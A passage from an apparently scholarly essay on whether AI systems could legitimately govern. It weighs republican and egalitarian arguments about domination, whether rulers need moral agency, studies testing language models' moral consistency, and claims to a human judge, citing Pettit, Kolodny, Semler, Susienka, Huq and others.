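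Sparks and Jayaram think Kolodny should agree that machines cannot be our superiors. In an earlier article, he wrote favourably about living under inherited laws, which he called rule by the "dead hand of the past". The dead cannot be our superiors because we have no social relations with them. Machines, unlike the dead, can enforce their laws, but Sparks and Jayaram think this does not make them our superiors. They add that a badly designed program may misapply the law, but it cannot twist the law in bad faith for private ends, as an official can.

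The argument is weakest where the law is vague. In the example, discretion disappeared because the legislature replaced "reasonable suspicion" with a precise list, which it could also have given to human officers. The program only ensures that the list is followed. If the legislature keeps the vague standard because no list could cover every case, the program has to work out what is reasonable. A language model could do that, but the law would leave as much discretion as before. A machine would make the choice instead of a person, and the man would be freer only if the machine had no will of its own.

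### Whose will the machine carries

A program with no will of its own might still carry out someone else's. Someone decided how near the alarm a man had to be and how closely he had to fit the description. If a police chief can change those settings, the man still depends on her will, even if he never meets her.

Sparks and Jayaram reply first that this would still be an improvement. Rulers can also use laws as instruments of their own power, but the republican philosopher Frank Lovett argues that people are less dominated once the powerful govern them by public rules. They know where they stand and can plan without currying favour. Sparks and Jayaram also argue that a program need not impose anyone's private will. The people's representatives can adopt it, limit it to factors everyone can accept, and allow appeals to a person or another program. They contrast this with a bank whose customers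 have no say over the officials who design its lending algorithm and cannot challenge its decisions.

The comparison with law has a limit, because a statute normally stays the same until a legislature openly changes it, while a company that runs the search program might be able to alter it overnight for a single district without telling anyone. Pettit distinguishes the possibility that someone will gain power over you from power that someone already has. People face only a risk of domination if thieves might one day steal the company's passwords, but engineers who can change the program today, and know it, already have power over everyone it governs, even if they never use it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door", and the engineers would be such doorkeepers.

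Automation can also concentrate power. A prejudiced designer can affect a whole country at once, far more people than a prejudiced officer can trouble on his beat. Kolodny should find this particularly worrying, because the designer is a human being and so can rank above other people. Sparks and Jayaram's first reply therefore looks too optimistic, but their second holds up if the public actually controls the program. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, similarly draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young to argue that the people whose actions a system shapes should govern its design and use democratically. The objection about owners would then be contingent, since it would not apply to a machine under effective public control.

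### Domination without a dominator

Some republicans deny that domination has to involve a particular person's will. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) imagines a mugger with a gun in a park. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person he threatens, domination is no different from interference.

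Gädeke argues that domination depends on the society around the park. Where people tolerate attacks on women, the mugger dominates the women he has seen but not the men, because the authorities would punish him only for robbing men. Women in that society also suffer what she calls systemic domination, even when the park is empty, because its sexist norms deny them the standing to command respect.

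If Gädeke is right, replacing the officer with a program may achieve little. Suppose the program treats people as suspicious because they live in a poor district. Residents have to plan their evenings around being searched, and people elsewhere learn to think of them as criminals, although no officer has picked on anyone. Sparks and Jayaram concede that on this view republicans would have no special reason to favour automation. They fall back on the argument from equality, that designers can restrict a program to acceptable factors more reliably than anyone can restrict a police officer. So a program could also reduce systemic domination, provided someone chose the right factors.

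This makes automation neither good nor bad in itself, because a program would spread equal or unequal standing depending on its rules, as officers with a printed list would. Sparks and Jayaram take theorists like Gädeke to hold that systems can dominate people, but Gädeke is more cautious and denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people within it. The power comes from the many people who follow unjust norms or go along with them, whom she calls peripheral agents. In the example, they would include the legislators who approved the rule about poor districts and the voters who didn't mind it. Under her theory, the people of the district therefore have a complaint against their fellow citizens but no separate one against the machine.

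### Answering back

Sparks and Jayaram admit that their conclusion feels uncomfortable, and they suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They think republicans and egalitarians struggle to explain this unease because both concentrate on getting rid of bad relationships and say little about good ones. Wilson (2024) makes a similar objection in a review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*. Wilson argues that people are vulnerable to one another, so they need assurance that others will not try to subordinate them. Lasting relations of mutual regard and courtesy provide that assurance, and Wilson thinks people may have a claim to those relations as well as a claim against inferiority.

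The value of a relationship with a police officer who is searching you is not obvious. Sparks and Jayaram first consider whether it lies in the possibility of the two changing places. Aristotle thought of democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn, and a machine never has to live under its own decisions. But people rarely change places in practice, since few judges ever stand trial. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson think it matters that the roles *could* have been reversed, because both sides can then see the decision as one that a community of equals imposes on itself. Sparks and Jayaram reply with an imaginary society that chooses its rulers at random in childhood and keeps them in power for life. Anyone could have been chosen, but it would be hard to regard the rulers' decisions as democratic.

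Sparks and Jayaram are more attracted to a third kind of reversal. The officer judges the man, but the man can also judge the officer, by blaming or resenting him, and the officer can feel the force of it. In a caste system, people at the bottom are not supposed to blame those at the top. With a machine, the man could criticise the decision, but his resentment would have no suitable target. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to a marriage in which the partners share every decision fairly but neither is open to the other's anger. Such a marriage seems to lack something. They remark that "Society, after all, isn't like a marriage," and are unsure whether politics needs the same thing.

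Wielinga and Buijsman cite studies in which people thought a procedure fairer if they had a chance to speak and the decision-maker seemed willing to consider their needs. They also describe an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. Letting the groups discuss and change the result did, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. As Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, the participants may simply have found that they could not improve on the result. Either way, the experiment supports giving people a voice more than it supports keeping human officials, since the decision the participants discussed was made by an algorithm.

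Sparks and Jayaram's proposal also conflicts with their original argument. The man's indignation can affect the search only if the officer has some discretion, which they wanted to remove. An officer who had to search everyone who met the conditions on the list might feel ashamed, but he would still have to go ahead. Officers probably also respond more to some people's indignation than to others'. A confident lawyer could talk her way out of a search that a frightened teenager could not. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that mutual vulnerability can itself make people less dominated, and they accept that the vulnerability need not be perfectly equal. In a police search, though, it is extremely unequal, because the officer risks hurt feelings while the person being searched risks arrest.

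### Whether machines still lack a will

In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram allow that people might be able to blame or resent a highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will". They set this aside as remote from their concerns, which was reasonable given that their examples were red-light cameras and fraud detection. But the AI agents of 2026 can make a plan to reach a goal, carry it out, detect when a step fails and try something else.

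Pettit's account of agency seems to cover AI systems, though it does not mention them. He counts something as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. Some agents only follow ready-made plans, like lifeguards with a drill for each kind of emergency. Others make their own plans, like a local council looking for ways to reduce danger on the roads and beaches. A red-light camera is at most the first kind of agent, while an AI told to reduce burglary and left to work out how would be the second.

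Such a machine may have a will even though people gave it its goal. A police officer's superiors tell him to reduce burglary, but the man he stops still depends on the officer's judgment about how to do it. Pettit's definition doesn't require consciousness either, since he applies it to states and other organised bodies, which have no feelings apart from those of their members. A defender of Sparks and Jayaram could reply that a state's will is ultimately made up of human wills and a machine's is not, but it is hard to see why that would make the machine's power less objectionable to the people under it.

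If an AI agent has a will in this sense, Sparks and Jayaram's main argument no longer applies to it. When it decides whether a man looks suspicious enough to search, he is subject to another agent's will, as he was with the officer. That alone is not domination, which also requires the absence of control. To avoid dominating him, the AI would have to meet the conditions Pettit sets for human officials. Courts would have to be able to overturn its decisions, and citizens would have to be able to change its powers or dismiss it. Republicans can therefore accept a machine ruler only if it is controlled, however well it governs. Republicanism gives no reason to prefer a human official under the same controls.

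But the controls would have to work in practice, and Rost doubts they could if the ruler were far more capable than its overseers. Republican theorists normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, but here the uncontrolled power would come from the gap in ability, which no reform would close. Gädeke's theory does not cover this case because she thinks of domination as something that happens among people. She explicitly sets aside a deity or an alien powerful enough to need no support from human norms.

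Kolodny's claim is against inferiority to other human beings, which has the strange result that even an AI with a will of its own, which nobody could remove from power, would make no one inferior. One of his reasons for the restriction is that it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body such as the state. That reason does not clearly apply to an AI agent, which people could talk to, flatter and obey much as they do a human superior. If intelligent aliens ruled the earth and treated humans as a lower caste, we would surely have a complaint about our rank. The claim should perhaps extend to any agent that can take part in a social hierarchy. If it does, an AI could make people inferior, unless the tempering factors that apply to human officials also applied to it.

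Kolodny could instead keep the restriction and raise a different objection. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable even without inferiority, though he thinks inferiority is more clearly objectionable. His original claim would still apply to any engineers or officials who could direct the machine. But if nobody could direct it, the engineers would be as subject to it as everyone else. On Kolodny's account, other people could not then complain that the machine made them inferior to the engineers, whereas a republican would say that everyone, including the engineers, had lost their freedom.

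## Moral agency: whether a ruler must be able to act for moral reasons

An AI told to reduce burglary may be an agent in Pettit's sense, but so is a burglar. A moral agent can also act for moral reasons, like someone who returns a lost wallet because its owner needs the money. A dog that fetches wallets for biscuits has the same effect but no such reason. Many people believe that only a moral agent is fit to govern and that no machine could be one. Their argument runs:

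1. Governing requires moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment requires acting for moral reasons.
3. Machines cannot act for moral reasons.
4. So machines should not govern.

None of these steps depends on how good the machine's decisions are, so the argument could hold even under the competence assumption.

### The version about weapons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs their first argument. Robots follow instructions, so a robot could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write it down as a complete set of principles, and nobody can. The philosopher John McDowell argued that applying even a carefully written moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some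 cases. Suppose a benefits office stops paying anyone who misses an appointment. It would soon need an exception for people in hospital, then perhaps another for a claimant who was sitting with a dying neighbour.

Danaher replies that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. He also thinks it unwise to say what AI can never do, since such claims tend to be disproved. Language models have largely proved him right. Zhu and Lazar note in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that many researchers once expected to have to program a moral theory into a machine. But training on enormous amounts of text, followed by human feedback, produced at least a certain kind of moral reasoning.

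The other argument applies however the machine is built. Danaher compares a soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a weapon that has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Critics of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that we should obviously use the weapon. The three philosophers answer that the ethics of war also requires people to fight for the right reasons. They imagine one soldier who shoots only legitimate targets but joined a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, and another who obeys every rule but is not moved at all by moral reasons. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man. An autonomous weapon would resemble the second soldier, and relying on such weapons would be like filling an army with men like him.

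They accept that a weapon could save enough lives to outweigh this objection, so they offer it as a pro tanto reason, not a decisive one. Young (2022) replies in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that human soldiers do not always act for ideal reasons either. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later conceded that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a soldier whether a machine or a person kills him.

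### Taxes, sentences and welfare

Theories of just war require a right intention, but no comparable theory requires one for setting fuel duty. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, do count the distribution of benefits and burdens, which is most of what a welfare ministry does, among the morally important decisions that people will hand to machines. The nearest equivalent to right intention in public administration is probably the legal rule against improper purposes. If a council refuses a café a licence because the owner made fun of the mayor, a court can cancel the refusal. But this rule only forbids bad reasons, so a tax inspector who applies the table of rates without thinking about fairness does not break it, and neither would a machine that had no reasons of its own.

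Criminal sentencing is closer to war. A judge who sends a man to prison also condemns what he did, and it is unclear whether something that cares nothing for the victim can condemn anything. (Whether the man has a claim to a human judge is a matter of dignity.) Most welfare claims depend on facts such as income and savings, and moral judgment matters only when the rules don't cover someone's situation, as with the woman and her dying neighbour. So the objection to machines in government is strongest where a decision expresses blame or where the rules don't cover the case.

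### Virtuous rulers and good laws

The Confucian tradition holds the strongest version of the first premise, because it requires a ruler to have a good character as well as good judgment. According to the *Analects*, people ruled by laws and punishments will avoid the punishments but feel no shame, while people led by virtue will correct themselves. The *Mencius* tells of a king who spared an ox on its way to be sacrificed because he could not bear its frightened look. Mencius told him that he would be a true king if he extended the same feeling to his subjects.

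The philosopher Han Fei disagreed in the third century BC. He thought very good and very bad rulers were both rare, so a state needed laws that would work under a mediocre one. He compared waiting for a sage to sending to distant Yue for an expert swimmer while a man drowned. An instrumentalist could make the same argument against waiting for virtuous politicians when a competent machine is available.

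Part of the Confucian case is about results. A compassionate king notices suffering that his officials overlook, but under the competence assumption the machine would notice it too. The rest is about the example a ruler sets. People may become more honest if they see an honest person in power, and it is doubtful that they could admire a machine in the same way. But they could still learn honesty from parents, teachers and colleagues, and if the loss were serious, an instrumentalist would count it against rule by AI.

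Sætra in effect sides with Han Fei. He distinguishes acting on one's own values from following an external code of ethics, and suggests that the second might be enough for a machine. He adds that if computers could never make decisions affecting people's wellbeing, we would have to give up automatic braking in cars. That is a good reply to a ban on all such decisions, but the premise concerns governing, which a braking system does not do. In Sætra's technocracy people choose society's goals, so they have already exercised much of the moral judgment that governing requires. The premise is harder to reject when the machine chooses the goals.

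### Whether a decision can be right if nobody means it

Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills. Historians have often suggested that some landowners in Parliament voted for it partly to get back at the mill owners, who had helped to end the tariffs on imported grain. If so, we might think less of those landowners, but the law was no worse and shortened the working day just as much. Legislators often vote for the same bill for incompatible reasons, so it is hard to identify the motive behind a law, let alone require it to be good.

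Jen Semler argues that a machine's decision can be correct without being a moral action. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler imagines an executive, Camilla, who must dismiss one of two employees and has no time to work out which is the right choice. Camilla could leave the decision to her assistant manager or to an AI that is just as accurate and gives equally good reasons. Semler thinks using the AI would be wrong because dismissing someone ought to be a moral action, and the AI would turn it into mere behaviour, like the wind knocking someone over. If the AI mistakenly picked Fabiana, one of the employees, it would harm her but could not wrong her, since it has no duties. Camilla might have wronged Fabiana by delegating the choice, but Fabiana's own complaint would be that she should have kept her job. Semler concludes that Fabiana's right to a fair decision becomes trivial if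 nothing can violate it.

This conclusion seems too strong. The company would keep its own duties, like the hospital that replaces its nurses with machines, so Fabiana could still have a right to a fair decision from it. Semler also assumes that the AI and the assistant are equally accurate. Many people would prefer the assistant in that case, but this does not settle how many unfair dismissals we should accept to keep a person making the choice.

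A better argument concerns officials who refuse orders. On the night the Berlin Wall opened in 1989, the border officer Harald Jäger let the crowd through without orders, partly because he feared that people would be hurt. A machine that pursued whatever goals it received could meet them better than any human official and still have no reason to object to monstrous ones. Engineers could give it a list of orders to refuse, but the list would run into McDowell's problem, since nobody can foresee every order that a decent person would disobey. So the second premise is most plausible where an official's conscience protects people from those who set the goals.

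### Feeling and responding to reasons

The third premise depends on what it takes to act for a moral reason. Many philosophers think it takes consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the agent. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) describes several versions of this view. One holds that nobody can understand that an act is wrong without feeling moral emotions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they cannot respond to reasons or govern themselves because they feel nothing.

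It is not obvious that a ruler must have suffered to act for moral reasons. The contrary view is attractive, because something that had never suffered might know only from other people that torture is wrong, as a colour-blind person knows that tomatoes are red. But a colour-blind driver can tell which traffic light is on from its position, and he stops to avoid hitting someone, as everyone else does, arguably without needing to see red to have that reason.

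Semler argues that a moral agent needs four capacities: to act intentionally, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to understand them. Semler thinks none of these requires consciousness. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich, for example, acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Many philosophers also treat companies as moral agents, though Semler admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because a company's members are conscious. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, similarly hold that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it.

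In the January 2025 thesis that contains the story of Camilla, Semler argues that the language models of the time had no beliefs, desires or intentions and so could not act at all, but that future systems could be moral agents. If that is right, the objection applies only to systems that are not moral agents. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser maintain that their objection, if correct, would hold for ever, but this assumes that no machine could ever have whatever moral judgment requires. Danaher thinks that assumption is far too uncertain to support a ban. The magical decision box does not help settle the question either, because nobody knows whether anything inside it responds to moral reasons.

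### Testing the moral judgment of language models

If moral agency requires only responding to reasons in the right way, experiments can provide some evidence of it. Researchers distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines as the capacity to give them for morally appropriate reasons. Joshua May, a philosopher who wrote a paper on such tests with researchers at Google DeepMind, explained the difference to the UAB Reporter (2026) with an example. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer if it learns that the lie protects a surprise party, but not if only the day changes.

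Some results are encouraging. *MoReBench* (2025) tests models on moral dilemmas, using philosophers' checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the points. Zhu and Lazar thought this unfair, because nobody answering an open question mentions everything relevant, so they asked models to write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. Three leading models' checklists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. But Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81 per cent. If such a weak model does nearly as well as the best, the test probably measures knowledge of what people consider morally relevant more than the ability to weigh it.

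Other experiments test whether verdicts change when they shouldn't. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered accounts of 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept the underlying conflicts the same and collected 129,156 judgments from four models. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it changed when the models judged the original text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed it 24.3 per cent of the time. The models were already old by 2026, but a tribunal that behaved like this would favour people who were good at presenting their case.

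Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as hurting someone or betraying a group. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should also judge cruelty worse than disrespect. Otherwise its choices cannot come from ranking the wrongs by how bad they are. Of the 60 sets of choices the researchers collected, 36 fitted a single ranking when a model had only to lean towards the worse wrong in each pair, but only 8 did when it had to pick that wrong at least 90 per cent of the time. Reversing the order of the two options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, physical harm fell from the worst of seven wrongs to the second least bad.

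Averaging hid most of this. When the researchers combined each model's answers, four of the five seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. A study that reported only averages could therefore make a model look much more principled than it was. But the models had to answer without reasoning first, and they might have done better if they had been allowed to reason. As Wasson and colleagues point out, people's moral choices also change with the order of the options, and nobody concludes from this that people are not moral agents.

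Training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to keep the same verdict when the order of presentation changed. It also tested the model on the same quarrel as told by each side. The model agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3 per cent of cases before training and 44.0 per cent afterwards.

These failures are evidence against moral competence in the models tested, because wording is not a moral reason. Success would be weaker evidence for competence, since Wasson and colleagues note that a process with no moral content could still produce a perfectly consistent ranking. No score could satisfy someone who thinks moral agency requires feeling, because a machine might give every right answer and feel nothing. May does not believe current AI is morally competent, but he thinks future systems might be.

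### Sætra's replies

Sætra offers two replies that work even if machines never become moral agents. The first is that something that cannot be moral cannot be immoral either. The second is that if power corrupts people, it is an advantage that a machine has no character to corrupt. An AI certainly won't approve a bridge in return for a holiday villa, but the experiment with the quarrels suggests that a lobbyist could sometimes get a favourable ruling just by telling it his side of the story. Better training might fix that, but a harder problem is that an amoral machine would lack Jäger's reason to disobey.

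His other reply is that human politicians do not have to pass a moral test, so it is unfair to set one for machines. This is largely true, although American states do require would-be lawyers to show good character, and many legislatures can remove officials for misconduct. We mostly presume that adults have an ordinary conscience because we have lived among people all our lives, and we can infer little about machines from that experience. Still, someone with no conscience who wins an election may legally take office. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that armies can't screen out every soldier who is indifferent to morality, but that tolerating a few is different from recruiting them as a matter of policy. Rule by AI would be a similar policy if the machines had no moral agency. Whether it would be a bad one depends on how much an official's motives matter when the decisions are better.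 Motives seem to matter rather little in that case, except where conscience acts as a safeguard.

### An AI that met the standard

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines that developers succeed in building an AI that is not conscious but recognises what is morally relevant and acts for moral reasons, not merely in line with morality. Semler thinks its lack of consciousness would still keep it from some roles in the moral community. But it could no longer be barred from office for lacking moral agency. A critic would have to rely on other grounds, such as self-government, or domination, since even a machine that acts morally would dominate people who could not remove it.

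Such an AI might also have a complaint about being excluded. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give something moral standing even if its life cannot go well or badly for it, so if he is right, an autonomous AI could matter morally without feeling anything. But moral standing does not include a right to hold office. A French surgeon of perfect character is not wronged by being ineligible for the presidency of Brazil, whereas a Brazilian citizen barred because of her religion would be. Whether exclusion wronged the AI would therefore depend partly on whether it counted as a member of the society and partly on why it was excluded. A law that barred it because machines have no morals would rest on a false claim about this AI, much as laws once kept women off juries on the ground that they were unfit to judge. A law that reserved office for human beings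 because people are entitled to govern themselves would not require denying anything about the AI's abilities or character.

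## Dignity and mercy: the claim to be judged by a human being

Suppose a judge sends a man to prison for life, and an AI would have passed the same sentence on the same evidence and given the same reasons. Many people feel that the man was entitled to have another human being decide his fate, and that he would have lost something if the AI had decided instead. Unlike the objection from self-government, which belongs to a whole people, this complaint would be his own, and he could make it even against an AI that acted for moral reasons.

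### What judges owe to defendants

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they can. The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought that judges know nothing we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes reach the right verdict, but only on a basis that no human being should accept. He opposed using computers to replace people in any role that calls for interpersonal respect, understanding and love.

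Part of this worry is about knowledge. A judge who has raised children may better understand what a prison sentence would do to a family. Under the competence assumption, the AI already takes such things into account, so only the worry about respect remains. Explaining that worry requires an account of what respect is.

Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) distinguishes appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone, which people can earn or lose. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding what to do. A judge who despises a murderer still owes him recognition respect and should, for instance, hear his side before sentencing him.

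The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, applies this idea to AI. She argues that when a decision could deprive someone of their liberty or a life-saving treatment, recognition respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of it. A judge does this by endorsing the sentence as her own, for this particular man, fully aware of what it will do to his life. She should also feel that weight, since such a decision "ought not leave us cold". Susienka thinks an AI cannot do any of this, because it has no emotions or self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability to harms such as illness, prison or the loss of a child. A judge who merely read out the AI's sentence would fail the defendant in the same way.

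Susienka focuses on judges and doctors because they have duties to particular people. Even if an AI could bear the moral weight, she doubts that we should hand it over to something outside human relationships. She also argues that getting the same treatment as everyone else is different from having a judge recognise you as an equal, so AI courts would not necessarily respect everyone equally by treating all defendants alike.

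Darwall's definition of respect does not by itself require a human judge. It concerns the weight that people give to personhood when they decide what to do, and it does not mention feelings or vulnerability. A legislature could satisfy it by setting up AI courts because it thought every defendant, as a person, deserved the most accurate sentence available. Susienka therefore needs a further reason why the respect has to come from the judge.

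The best reason to want a human judge is probably that some acts carry meaning only if a person intends them. When a customer dies, a bank's computer can send the widow a letter of condolence, but if nobody at the bank knows about the death, nobody has offered her any sympathy. Through a prison sentence, the community likewise tells the defendant and the victim what it thinks of the crime. But a sentence, unlike a letter of condolence, also determines how long a man spends in prison. If human judges gave one defendant in ten two years too many and an AI did so to one in a hundred, most defendants would have good reason to give up a human judge's concern in exchange for a lower risk of those extra years.

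The law offers some guidance on how seriously to take the complaint that a judge did not care. In 2008 the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial for two men because the judge had repeatedly fallen asleep, failing to supervise the trial and distracting the jury. No court would order a new trial because a judge who paid close attention and decided correctly had felt nothing. We might think less of such a judge, and the defendant might reasonably resent her, but this would be a small grievance compared with an unjust sentence.

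Human officials often feel very little about the cases they decide. The sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracy worked best when it kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of its work, and someone who decides forty benefit claims in a morning has little time for each. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against concluding from human failings that machines should take over, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Susienka fears that turning to AI would mean giving up on improving ourselves. These are good reasons to reform a benefits office. But to know what a claimant would lose if a machine took over, she has to compare the official she would actually have met, who might have spent four minutes on her file, with the machine.

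### Whether there is a right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate of such a right, but his *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) argues against it. Huq first asks what the right could mean. People design every machine and choose the data it learns from, so every machine decision already has a human element. The right must therefore be a right to have a person look at the case after the machine has dealt with it.

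Huq then asks what could justify this right. He finds dignity too vague to help unless it is defined, citing a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses. He also doubts that people always show more respect than machines do. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her. Huq points to Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

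A human decision-maker does not guarantee respect either. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the authorities to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. Human officials would have given the order, but the court held that the law violated human dignity by treating the people on board as objects.

Huq's other main argument is about mistakes. He discusses a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. But Huq points out that human reviewers also overturn correct decisions. In several studies, probation officers who overrode a statistical risk score made its predictions less accurate. And the people who appeal may be those with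 the most money or education rather than the best cases. He concludes that Taylor should object to the flawed system, and that she should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than to human review.

This answers someone who wants a human reviewer to reduce errors, but Susienka's claim would hold even if the reviewer never changed a decision. Huq discusses a similar claim in a footnote, that the state's legitimacy depends on people taking part personally in decisions about them. He accepts that his legal examples cannot refute it and says only that he does not find it compelling.

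Susienka and Huq also disagree about statistics. She says that she would deserve a judgment on her own case, not "a report about people like me". Huq replies that human judgment relies on generalisations too, and that a machine can take in evidence about an individual. He accepts that the worry has some force when the question is what a person has already done. If nine in ten people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying, it would be unjust to fine someone in the audience on that basis alone, even though he is probably guilty. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb over would be different, because it depends on what he himself did. But an AI judge could also hear the witness or watch a recording of the fence, so the objection is to relying on statistics alone, whether the judge is a person or a machine.

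Huq thought machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and would remain so for the foreseeable future, because they could only make predictions from past data. That claim has become less plausible. He also called this limit technical, not moral, so it disappears under the competence assumption. The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in a paper also called *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, including dignity. He would replace it with legal mechanisms that foster human agency by means other than putting a person in the loop.

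### Whether people find human judges fairer

If being judged by a machine is an insult, we might expect people to notice it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of a procedure in which a man called John Smith always lost. Depending on the story, he was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could work out how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. They described both the humans and the algorithms as highly competent.

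People rated human judges slightly fairer than AI judges. Innovation Origins, a technology news site, reports that there were 6,000 participants and that human judges scored an average of 4.4 out of 7. A hearing raised the scores of both, even though John's hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words. An AI that gave John a hearing, or a decision he could follow, seemed about as fair as a human judge who did not. An AI court could therefore seem as fair as a human court by offering more than the human court does, which would be easiest where human courts offer very little.

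The researchers also examined what caused the gap. It seemed to come mainly from a belief that human judges were more accurate and thorough, and less from a feeling that the algorithm had not understood John or let him speak. Susienka's argument would lead us to expect the reverse. The finding also suggests that the gap could close as people learn how accurate AI is. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly predicts that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for artificial ones. But the researchers' analysis of the causes was exploratory, and the participants were reading about someone else's case. People who had faced a robot judge themselves might agree with The Nation's (2026) claim that such judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard.

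More recent experiments found that people consider an algorithm's judgment fairer when a person has the final say. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human judge, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation either thoroughly or briefly. Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human judge, but adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the review was minimal. This held fully for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. Similarly, the 264 participants in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) rated joint decisions about as fair as human ones and AI decisions as less fair.

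Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, in which a token human makes a bad automated process look legitimate. A plan in the US state of Nevada shows how this could happen. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would read the transcript and evidence from a hearing about unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would check and sign. Officials hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The experiments suggest that many people would think this about as fair as a ruling by the referee alone. Susienka could not agree, because nobody bears the weight of a decision in five minutes. So if people do have the claim she describes, their sense of fairness is a poor guide to whether an official has met it.

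### Mercy and forgiveness

A judge can also let someone off more lightly than the law requires, and religious writers have put particular weight on this power. Pope Francis said in 2023 that we must not let algorithms exclude compassion, mercy and forgiveness, or the hope that people can change. His successor, Leo XIV, wrote an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on safeguarding the human person in an age of AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

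Forgiveness can be political as well as personal. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who fully confessed to politically motivated crimes. Through an amnesty, a people gives up its claim to punish those who wronged it. A perfectly aligned AI might have judged better than any commission which amnesties would keep the peace, and it could have recommended them. But it would have had no claim of its own to give up, because nobody had wronged it, and the same is true of a foreign expert, however wise.

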